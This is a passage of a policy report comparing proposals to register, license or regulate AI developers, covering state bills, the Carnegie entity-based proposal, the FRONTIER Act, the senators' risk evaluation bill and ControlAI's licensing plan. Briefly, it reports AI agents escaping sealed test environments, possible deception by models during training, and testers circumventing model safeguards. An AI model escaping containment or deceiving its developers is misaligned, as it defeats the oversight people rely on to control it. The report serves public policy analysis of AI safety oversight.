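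Senator Barry Finegold of Massachusetts used ChatGPT to help draft his bill, S.31, and said so in its title. The bill covered generative models with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023). Companies operating such models would have had to register with the attorney general within 90 days after the law took effect, Governing reported.

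Unlike Pennsylvania's form, Barry Finegold's proposed registration came with duties. The summary on his *Data Privacy* page lists regular risk assessments, security for personal data, informed consent, and measures against discrimination and plagiarism. The company would have given the attorney general details of the model and its data practices. But it would have carried out the risk assessments itself, and registering would have notified the attorney general without requiring permission.

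In December 2023 a committee merged S.31 with a dozen other bills, mostly about cybersecurity, and sent the combined bill to the Senate's budget committee. It stayed there until the end of 2024, when the Massachusetts Legislature's record for *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023) ends with "No further action taken".

Senator Michael Moore refiled the merged bill in January 2025. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) would have a board of officials, academics, campaigners and business people survey every use of automated decision systems in the state. The board would ask how organisations test their systems, what data they train them on and whether outsiders can audit them. It could also write binding rules, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation.

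A separate cybersecurity board could set minimum security standards for most businesses, on subjects including AI and penetration testing, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. These powers matter more for safety than S.31's register did. The board could in principle require an AI developer to protect its model weights, because the duty would fall on the company and cover everything on its computers. Enforcement would not require a list of AI companies.

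### New York: a licence for each system

Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced the most ambitious of the 2023 bills, A8195, in New York in October 2023. The bill, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2023), would require anyone operating a "high-risk" AI system in the state to have a licence from the secretary of state. A company that already held one would need a supplemental licence for each further high-risk system it developed. The bill therefore combined an entity-level rule with something close to a model-level rule.

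The secretary could inspect source code, logs and records, question people under oath, and charge the company for the examination. Every licence holder needed a way to shut its system down safely and indefinitely. It also had to set up an ethics and risk board of at least five people, excluding its own officers and directors. The board had to write a yearly report on each system that assessed all possible uses, however unlikely, which would be impossible for a general-purpose chatbot. A board member who misrepresented the severity of a risk could go to jail for six months.

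Refusing to register could have far worse consequences for a company than in the other states. The secretary could order a company to stop developing and offering a system while officials reviewed whether it needed a licence. If a hearing found that it did, the company had to keep the system offline until it registered. Those who had knowingly avoided registration risked punitive fines and a ban on future licences. The general civil penalty could reach the company's gain from the violation or the damage it caused, whichever was greater, so it would at least have grown with the size of the business.

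The licensing test was poorly suited to dangerous models. An application contained names, addresses and known uses, but no test results. The secretary could refuse it if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the people involved did not inspire confidence, a test similar to those regulators apply to moneylenders. An honest and experienced company could pass even if its model gave accurate advice on growing a pathogen. The bill did ban some systems outright, including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but a general-purpose model with a dangerous skill would not clearly fall under any of the bans.

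The department could have filled this gap through rules. A8195 instructed it to write regulations to prevent the creation and spread of systems able to cause substantial harm without justification. A requirement to pass a test for dangerous abilities would fit that instruction quite well. The office that will run New York's register of large developers has no comparable mandate, so a court would be more likely to strike down a testing rule from that office.

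A8195 also barred a company from releasing a modification or upgrade until the secretary consented, a requirement that causes trouble for most software licensing schemes. If the secretary didn't answer within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the change counted as approved. American device makers once had a similar right to start selling when the FDA missed its deadline, until Congress removed it in 1990. Thirty business days is about six weeks, so a developer that changed its model every month would file each request before the answer to the last one was due, and an overworked department would end up approving changes by default.

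The bill also defined a modification as a change to the source code. A modern AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so a developer can greatly alter what a model can do by retraining it, without changing the code. Read literally, the bill required approval for a new button in a chatbot's interface but perhaps not for a new round of training. The ban on letting a system's code spread beyond control also referred to source code, and so had the same flaw. Officials' periodic reviews covered a system's "outcomes" as well as its code, so they might still have noticed the effects of retraining, but only after the release.

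The bill never left the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). Vanel tried again in January 2025 with A3356. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025) keeps the earlier definitions, including the references to source code. LegiList's *A 3356* (2025) shows the new bill back in the same committee in January 2026.

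### Who counts as an AI company

All these bills poorly defined the companies they were meant to cover. Pennsylvania's HB 49 defined AI as computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which includes spam filters and satellite navigation. The 2025 Massachusetts bill defined an automated decision system as any program meant to aid human decisions using an algorithm, and an algorithm as any set of rules for making a calculation, so a bakery's spreadsheet for working out how much flour to order would qualify.

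Another New York bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8214A* (2024), would have required companies "whose primary business purpose is related to artificial intelligence" to register every two years for $200. It tried to avoid defining AI by identifying these companies through three codes from the standard North American industry classification, which cover computer systems design, software publishing, and the manufacture of broadcasting and wireless equipment. Every publisher of accounting software that sold in New York would have had to register, as would makers of radio transmitters, but an AI laboratory classified under scientific research would not.

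The bill's penalties were severe for such a crude list. A violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000, and the attorney general could ask a court to bar a company that knowingly failed to register from selling AI in the state for up to ten years. *Assembly Bill A10364* (New York State Senate, 2024) is the Assembly's version, introduced at the request of Alex Bores. The Senate bill was last in committee.

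In 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The state wouldn't have to decide which businesses are AI companies. The reports would go to the Department of Labor, and a company that didn't send one would face a fine of $500 a day. The Post-Journal's *Legislature Passes AI Reporting Requirement* (2026) reported that one senator called the bill "very onerous", but that it passed the Assembly by 105 votes to 35 and was due to go to the governor.

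Counting employees is easy and suits a bill about jobs, but it would be a poor test for a safety register because a company's headcount has little to do with how dangerous its models are. For each definition, the table gives an example of a business it would probably have covered and one it would probably have missed.

| Bill | Who is covered | Probably covered | Probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|
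| Pennsylvania HB 49 (2023) | Businesses operating AI systems in the state | A shop with a customer-service chatbot | A developer whose systems all run elsewhere |
| Massachusetts S.31 (2023) | Operators of generative models with a billion parameters | A start-up with a small text generator | A capable specialised model just under the limit |
| New York A8195 (2023) and A3356 (2025) | Operators of "high-risk" systems | A clinic whose AI software stores patient records | A general-purpose model still in training |
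| New York S8214A (2024) | Companies with one of three industry codes | A maker of radio transmitters | A laboratory classified under research |
| Massachusetts S.49 (2025) | Organisations in the state that use automated decision systems | The bakery with the spreadsheet | A developer with no presence in the state |
| New York A 9581 (2026) | Firms with more than 50 staff, and public companies | A large law firm that uses no AI | A private AI laboratory with 40 staff |

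A register that is too broad is mostly a problem for the people who have to use it. If a state has 500,000 businesses and a fifth of them use AI, a register of businesses that use AI would have 100,000 entries. At one hour per entry, ten officials would need more than five years to check them all once, and the few developers that could cause a catastrophe would be listed alongside restaurants and estate agents.

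A narrow register has the opposite weakness. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering only the largest models, he objected that it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by letting the European AI Office designate a model below the compute threshold. An early draft of SB 53, California's later law, only let the attorney general propose that the legislature extend the law to smaller developers, and legislators dropped that provision before the bill passed.

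### What California added to its list of data brokers

California's register of data brokers shows how a state can add duties to a plain list of companies. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, mostly about people who have never dealt with them. A 2019 law made them register and pay a fee. The Delete Act of 2023 used the register as the basis for a central deletion system, DROP, which lets a person ask all the listed brokers at once to delete their data. New York's governor has announced a mandatory register of data brokers with a similar deletion system, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

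China's filing procedure more or less became a safety rule through use, but California needed a second statute before it could use its broker register to pass on deletion requests. Already having the register made that step easier, because the state can't pass on a request to a broker it doesn't know about.

Deletion suits a register unusually well because every broker can carry out the same instruction, and an investigator can test a broker by sending a request and checking whether the data is still for sale. A few AI duties would suit a register for similar reasons. For example, an office with a list of frontier developers could warn all of them about a new way around models' safeguards and require each to report within a week whether its own models were vulnerable. Testing for dangerous abilities is less suited to a register, because evaluators need access to the model, the right tests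 change as models improve, and somebody has to judge the results.

The heavier the duties attached to a register, the more a company gains by staying off it. A data broker that never registers, for example, receives no deletion requests. AI developers should be easier to find than data brokers. Most people couldn't name a data broker, but a company that trains a frontier model needs an enormous amount of computing power and usually wants customers to know about the model. Smaller developers, and those that keep their models for internal use, would be harder to find.

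### Which approaches became law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills on frontier models with the EU's rules and two voluntary schemes, through June 2026. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have become law, and all three require developers to write and publish a safety framework. SB 1047 failed, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending.

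The provisions that failed would have let someone stop a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has a similar requirement. The RAISE Act lost its ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. CSIS attributes such losses largely to industry opposition and concern that the provisions were too prescriptive. It expects the argument for mandatory restraint to grow stronger, since a developer that holds back a dangerous model today does so voluntarily.

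Independent evaluation has done a little better. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but later removed it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement, and its law also makes evaluators report any breaches they find and can penalize them. CSIS worries that this will discourage independent researchers. That seems a fair concern while there are few qualified evaluators, but auditors are also a weak check if they risk nothing by missing a problem.

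CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice passed. Its comparison omits the broader bills to register or license AI businesses, which complicate that conclusion. Pennsylvania's HB 49 was lighter than anything CSIS examined, but it never got past its first committee. Most bills die for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded calendar or a sponsor in the minority party, so one failure is weak evidence. Still, a bill's chances probably depend on how many companies it covers as well as how much it demands of them.

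The laws that passed cover very few companies. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models had used more than 10^26 FLOP in training by May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. That count is probably too low, because developers often don't publish their training compute, but the true number is still small. Most of these companies already had safety frameworks, so the laws required little new of them. A licence like the one in A8195 would also have reached hospitals, banks, carmakers and advertisers, giving each of those industries a reason to oppose it.

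## The proposal to regulate developers instead of models

The state laws passed in 2025 and 2026 apply to a developer only once it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under their proposal, a law would cover any company that spends enough on developing general-purpose AI, whatever its models look like, and would address all of the company's risky activities together.

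### The trigger and the duties

The paper's sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, so an insurer building software to sort claims would not be covered, however much it spent. Because the test includes planned spending, it can cover a newcomer in its first year of high spending, whereas New York's revenue test applies only after a year of high sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and would also consider counting only spending on computing power or combining a spending test with a compute threshold.

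The proposal leaves open what the covered companies must do, and its authors say they may disagree with each other about it. Under the lightest version, companies would disclose how they train, test and guard their systems. A stricter version would make them adopt plans for managing severe risks, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before risky decisions. For the strictest version, the authors point to nuclear power, where each site needs its own operating licence and is inspected continuously. The proposal could therefore include licensing but doesn't require it.

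Their most developed example concerns disclosure. New York will require a report with each new or substantially modified model, so somebody has to decide when a model counts as new. That is hard when developers constantly retrain models, combine them and wrap them in other software. Under an entity-level rule, a company would instead report at set intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, whether or not that counted as a new model. It would also report between those dates if it was about to make a decision likely to cause a big jump in capability or a serious risk.

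### Why start with the company

One argument for regulating developers is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called it the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that need scrutiny. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Models of this kind also perform better when they have more computing power while answering, which is not counted in training compute.

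Lawmakers have dealt with some of this. California's law and the main federal bill count compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training run. LawAI, a legal research institute, still considers compute thresholds effective if lawmakers pair them with other tools and a competent body keeps them up to date. Updates matter because frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest run in two years would use 16 times as much compute as today's largest. But updating the threshold does not address Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint, which is about what it measures.

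They also doubt that anyone can count training compute consistently. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that turns out to be useless. States could disagree on whether that compute counts, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them, since the law would apply to a company only once it found one.

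Ball argued earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that compute is a cost, so developers try to use less of it even without regulation. They also try to spend less money, which slightly weakens the argument for a spending trigger. But a company that finds a cheaper way to train will probably spend the saving on more training, so its total budget should be steadier than the compute used for any one model.

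Second, a lot of the danger arises inside the company, before any release or without one. A foreign government could steal an important algorithm and train its own model with it. A disloyal employee could sabotage safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop them taking risks. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one might be a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about making pathogens, while another is much weaker but has that knowledge. Someone reviewing either model alone might find little to worry about.

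*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) supports this part of the argument by tracing gaps in European and American rules to an assumption, inherited from product law, that duties begin when a product reaches the market. New York's requirement for quarterly summaries on internal use is one attempt to fill these gaps, and it already applies to the company as a whole.

Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan appeal to legal precedent. American regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as companies, with different requirements for firms of different sizes, while drug regulation begins with the individual drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to whether the maker can still change the risk after the sale. Bad management can make a sound financial product dangerous overnight, but a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer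 does. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like a financial product, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep responding.

The comparison with drugs weakens the proposal when a developer publishes a model's weights. Nothing the company does afterwards makes the copies safer, so they resemble a drug that has already shipped. By the proposal's reasoning, a check on the product before release would suit them better.

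### Two developers compared

Suppose a large developer, Atlas, spends $3 billion a year and trains twelve models, each with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. None is the biggest in the world, but Atlas runs hundreds of copies together as agents and uses them in its own research. A small developer, Wren, spends $40 million and trains a single biology model with 10^24 FLOP. The model turns out to be good at making viruses more contagious.

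| Trigger | Atlas | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year on AI development | Covered | Missed |
| A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Covered, for each of the twelve | Missed |
| A model above 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion of spending | Missed | Missed |
| A dangerous ability shown in tests | Covered if a model shows one | Covered, if somebody runs the test |

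If Epoch AI's short list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is even roughly complete, some of the world's biggest spenders were, like Atlas, still below that line in May 2026, even though they could easily have afforded a larger run. In that case, the spending trigger would cover real companies that the compute threshold misses.

The fourth row of the table is close to the test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan launched in July. Under that bill, a "large" developer must have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. "Very large" developers need $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. The three-year window covers companies that steadily spend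 $400 million a year, which the Carnegie test would miss. A laboratory funded by investors and without revenue would fall outside both tiers, however much it spent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected mixed laws of this kind. They thought a model-based trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined her on the new version.

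### Small developers and published weights

Wren is the most serious problem for the proposal. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, the companies that matter will include many that spend far less than $1 billion. The authors accept this and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those companies. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception by models during training, and that society would have to protect its critical infrastructure against everyone else.

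That reply is reasonable, but it is a large concession, because help with biological weapons is one of the main reasons people want these laws, and a small specialised model could also pose that risk. Open-weight releases add to the problem, since a small company can start from a large company's published model and pay only for the last stage of training. A spending trigger would have covered Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the hacking-capable GLM-5.3, only if its budget exceeded the threshold, and American officials would still have had to enforce the law against a company in China.

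Many supporters see the exemption for small firms as the main appeal. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to research spending, which spares start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a different draft with a 10^25 threshold, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He was more open to rules limited to true frontier companies.

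Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. Compute tracks cost closely, so a threshold that rises over time would require testing only from developers that can afford it, and restrictions would depend on the test results. This would let regulators examine each large model, which a spending trigger alone would not do. It would still miss Wren, whose model would never be tested.

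Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That would include systems from an efficient laboratory with a small budget, but somebody has to run the benchmarks before the definition can be applied, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer to count compute or dollars. Wren's biology model would fall outside this definition too because it is not general-purpose.

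Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If the cost of building a dangerous model fell to $50 million, only Congress could extend the law to the companies building such models.

### Affiliates and accounting

A company could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing itself. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million a year would all stay below $1 billion, though the group would have spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. The test in banking law is whether companies are under common control, and in labour law it is whether they really operate as one enterprise. Courts can also sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts to evade the rule to be obvious because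 so few firms work at the frontier.

Most legislators add together the figures for the whole corporate group. California counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for revenue and spending. The July draft defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is under another's control or common control through one. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well read the definition to include direct control, and Congress could fix it by adding the word "directly".

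Independent companies that divide the work by contract are harder to deal with. One firm could prepare the data, a second could do the main training run and a third the fine-tuning. Because they have no common owner, a rule that combines affiliates' spending would not apply to them, and each could truthfully report spending below the threshold.

Spending is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer pays $4 billion a year for computing power, which it uses both to train models and to answer customers. If it attributes 20 percent to development, it has spent $800 million and falls below the Carnegie threshold. At 30 percent the figure is $1.2 billion and the law applies. The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole by counting money regardless of how the company treats it for accounting or tax, but the company still has to decide what is "attributable" to development. The bill also counts spending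 on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

Compute figures are no easier to check than spending figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own numbers and have no independent technical way to verify them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some recommended counting rules, such as ignoring discarded branches of training, would let developers leave out large parts of their work. Spending at least appears in invoices and company accounts that auditors already examine. The exact spending figure also matters only to companies near the threshold, so a developer that spends $20 billion a year gains nothing from disputing a few hundred million.

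### Whether a duty on the company reaches a release

A company can follow every company-wide rule and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer reports to the government each January and April, finishes training a model in February and releases it in March. The April report would come too late to affect the release. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an extra disclosure before major decisions, but the company would judge which decisions were major and could go ahead after disclosing them. Stopping the release would take a stronger requirement, such as approval from an auditor.

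*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, May 2026) criticised a later post by Ball because it might leave the impression that AI is a single object to govern, when interventions work quite differently at different layers of the technology. The criticism also has some force against the Carnegie proposal. Company-wide duties suit weight security and insider threats, where the whole organisation has to behave well every day. But publishing a set of weights is a single, irreversible decision, and a general duty to manage risk gives a regulator no particular moment at which to intervene.

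The FRONTIER Act combines spending tiers with rules for individual models. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a specific model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

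### What a registrar could do, and what needs a supervisor

The FRONTIER Act also contains a register, so it is easy to compare a plain registration duty with the kind of regime Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. The disclosure statement is almost a copy of New York's, except that companies must renew it every year and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The penalty for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting duties is much higher, at up to $1 million a day for each violation.

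A registrar could administer much of the spending trigger without knowing anything about AI. It could collect each company's annual development budget, certified by an accountant, record which companies belong to the same group, and write to any that seemed to be missing. Dubai's registrar of companies could probably do this. The statement in the FRONTIER Act asks for names, offices, owners and contacts, but not for spending or subsidiaries. Unless the Commerce Department added those questions to the form, officials could see which companies had declared themselves large developers but would have no figures to help them find the others.

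Judging how a company handles its risks takes a specialist with access to its records, staff and systems. The bill gives this work to two kinds of private examiner. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months, to judge whether the framework was good enough. If a framework promised only a single test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the test was so easy to pass that it revealed nothing, the auditor would still find that the company had kept its promise. A verifier could object that the promise was worthless, but a developer that had spent $9 billion in three years would not need to hire one.

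## Proposals to license models above a threshold

Licensing each model would require a developer to get permission before a particular training run or release. This would give a regulator a definite moment to intervene, which company-wide duties lack. Researchers, campaigners and US senators have proposed such licences since 2023. Most of the proposals use training compute to decide which models need a licence, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether the developer should get one.

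### The proposals of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early and detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. Some contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

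The paper described two kinds of licence. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new model widely, and would get it by showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier, and to get one the developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. The paper found precedents for controlling research as well as sales. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

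Anderljung and colleagues did not want to license the models of 2023, because the burden might have been disproportionate to the risk. They reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not control. They noted that a government could license either the activity or the company, so their proposal would fit an entity-level rule as well as a model-level one.

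In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework set no compute threshold and did not say what test result would justify refusing a licence. Congress did not enact it.

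### The 2025 Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, the same two senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and training details. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties. Breaches would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

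That minimum is a thousand times New York's daily fine for a missing disclosure statement. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, it would be less than 2 percent of revenue. The fine would probably be enough to make a large company cooperate with the testers, since cooperation costs little by comparison, but it might not be enough to make the company give up a profitable model.

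The bill, however, sets no standard that a model must meet in testing. Government testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated attacker and then send the developer a formal report. Even if the report found that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer could still release it, having met the bill's requirements. The bill also does not state whether the developer must wait for the report. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the scheme as testing before release, but the bill bans release only by a developer that isn't complying with the duties to take part and supply information.

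Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it backs a demand for information with a penalty, and expected it to become active regulation. The review also noted that the bill provides no new money. The "adverse AI incidents" that the department would have to study include loss of control, use by foreign adversaries and a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. Nobody could measure the last of these by testing one model.

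The bill would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements, based on the test results. The secretary would update the plan every year until the programme expired after seven years. Testing models before setting licensing requirements makes sense if officials don't yet know which results should block a release. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

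### One model under ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies building AI more capable than humans, has published a much stricter plan called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It has a general version and versions for Britain and the United States. All three would turn the government's existing AI testing institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

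- A training licence would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the senators' bill.
- A compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second.
- An application licence would cover developers that build products on a licensed model.

A company might want to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it as a chatbot. Training would take about three months on 5,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second.

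| Stage | What the regulator would see | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A plan for managing risks, with procedures for shutting the model down | The regulator, by refusing a training licence |
| Renting chips | The cloud provider's records of its hardware and customers | The provider, by turning away a customer without a training licence |
| After training | An argument that the model is safe, at a time the plan leaves open | The regulator, if the argument is missing or weak |
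| Launching the chatbot | An application, with its purposes and sectors in the American version | The regulator, unless the application qualifies for automatic approval |
| After launch | Whatever monitoring finds | An expert board, by ordering a shutdown |

The regulator would grant or refuse the training licence, its firmest decision, when it knew least, because it would have only a written plan and no model to test. The plan has to match the promises that sixteen AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, when they agreed to publish safety frameworks. A company could write an excellent plan and then train a model with unexpected abilities, which is one of the problems that led Anderljung and colleagues to propose licensing.

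ControlAI's plan has no separate licence for releasing the finished model. A chatbot that gives customers access to the licensed model would presumably need an application licence, but applications with no significant increase in capability would get automatic approval. Read literally, that would include the chatbot, because it adds nothing to the model's abilities. The deployment licence in the 2023 paper would require a decision at the point of release.

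The plan relies instead on a list of banned capabilities, which would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, that can escape the environments meant to contain them, or that improve or develop other AI systems. They could not develop or deploy a system without a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system won't use its dangerous abilities. In the general version, the regulator could punish a breach by withdrawing licences, deleting the system or pursuing criminal charges.

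Leading developers would break some of these bans today. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. That is AI improving AI, and several developers' agents had also broken out of sealed test environments by September 2026. If a regulator enforced the bans as written, the plan would work more like a halt to frontier development than a licence. Given its aims, ControlAI might well accept that.

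The compute licence would cover even fairly modest clusters. A hundred of the chips in the example would meet the 10^17 threshold, although they would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The low threshold makes it harder to hide a training run, but it would also bring in clusters that could never train a frontier model in a useful time. It would still leave gaps, since ten sites with 90 chips each would all be exempt. Together they could in theory finish a 10^25 run in a little over four months, although training across separate sites is harder and slower. The developer would still need a training licence, but no cloud provider would have a duty to check for one.

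### Compute as the trigger, capability as the test

Companies already set capability thresholds for their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI's compared the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "high" level covered models that could help either a moderately skilled person make a known weapon or an expert make a new one. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, but neither sets the levels.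 A licensing authority would have to choose a threshold and defend it.

A capability threshold can't be applied until there is a model to test, so licensing plans use compute to decide which developers must apply for a license. This works well as long as capability rises with compute, but at least three developments are weakening that relationship.

One problem is that training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by half every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over three years. A model with that ability would then be exempt from both the senators' bill and ControlAI's training licence.

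In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A company might use a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to write millions of worked solutions, then train a second model on them with a hundredth of the compute. The second model would be far below either threshold but would have much of the first one's skill in the subjects the solutions covered. A rule could also count the compute used for the larger model, but that would be hard to apply if the smaller model's developer were a different company that had bought access to the larger one.

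Models can also gain from extra computation at the time of use, as o1 did, or from trying a problem many times. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. A hacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so the model is nearly certain to succeed for anyone willing to pay for the extra computation. A licence test that allowed only one attempt would record a 5 percent success rate and might pass the model. Repeated attempts help less where failures are slow and expensive to detect, as they would be for somebody trying to grow a pathogen.

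A threshold can also cover models that aren't dangerous. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that generates video and has no dangerous skills. If a scheme tests every model above the threshold, this error leads only to an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious because that model isn't tested, so a lower threshold may be worth the extra testing.

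A regulator can try to keep up by moving the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on what the threshold is for. One meant to cover only the world's most advanced models has to rise as companies use more compute, while one meant to catch a particular danger, such as help with a nerve agent, has to fall as models need less compute to pose that danger. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could use dangerous abilities found in one model to predict which later training runs were likely to produce them. The threshold would then fall and the number of licence holders would grow. Changes would be slow under the senators' bill, because a new definition would take effect only after Congress had passed a resolution approving it. ControlAI would leave the thresholds to the regulator's expert board and use benchmarks of general intelligence alongside compute.

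### Whether a test can justify a refusal

A test can show quite convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability. If testers watch it break into a well-defended network without help, a regulator has a sound reason to refuse a licence. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, or that it will not misbehave.

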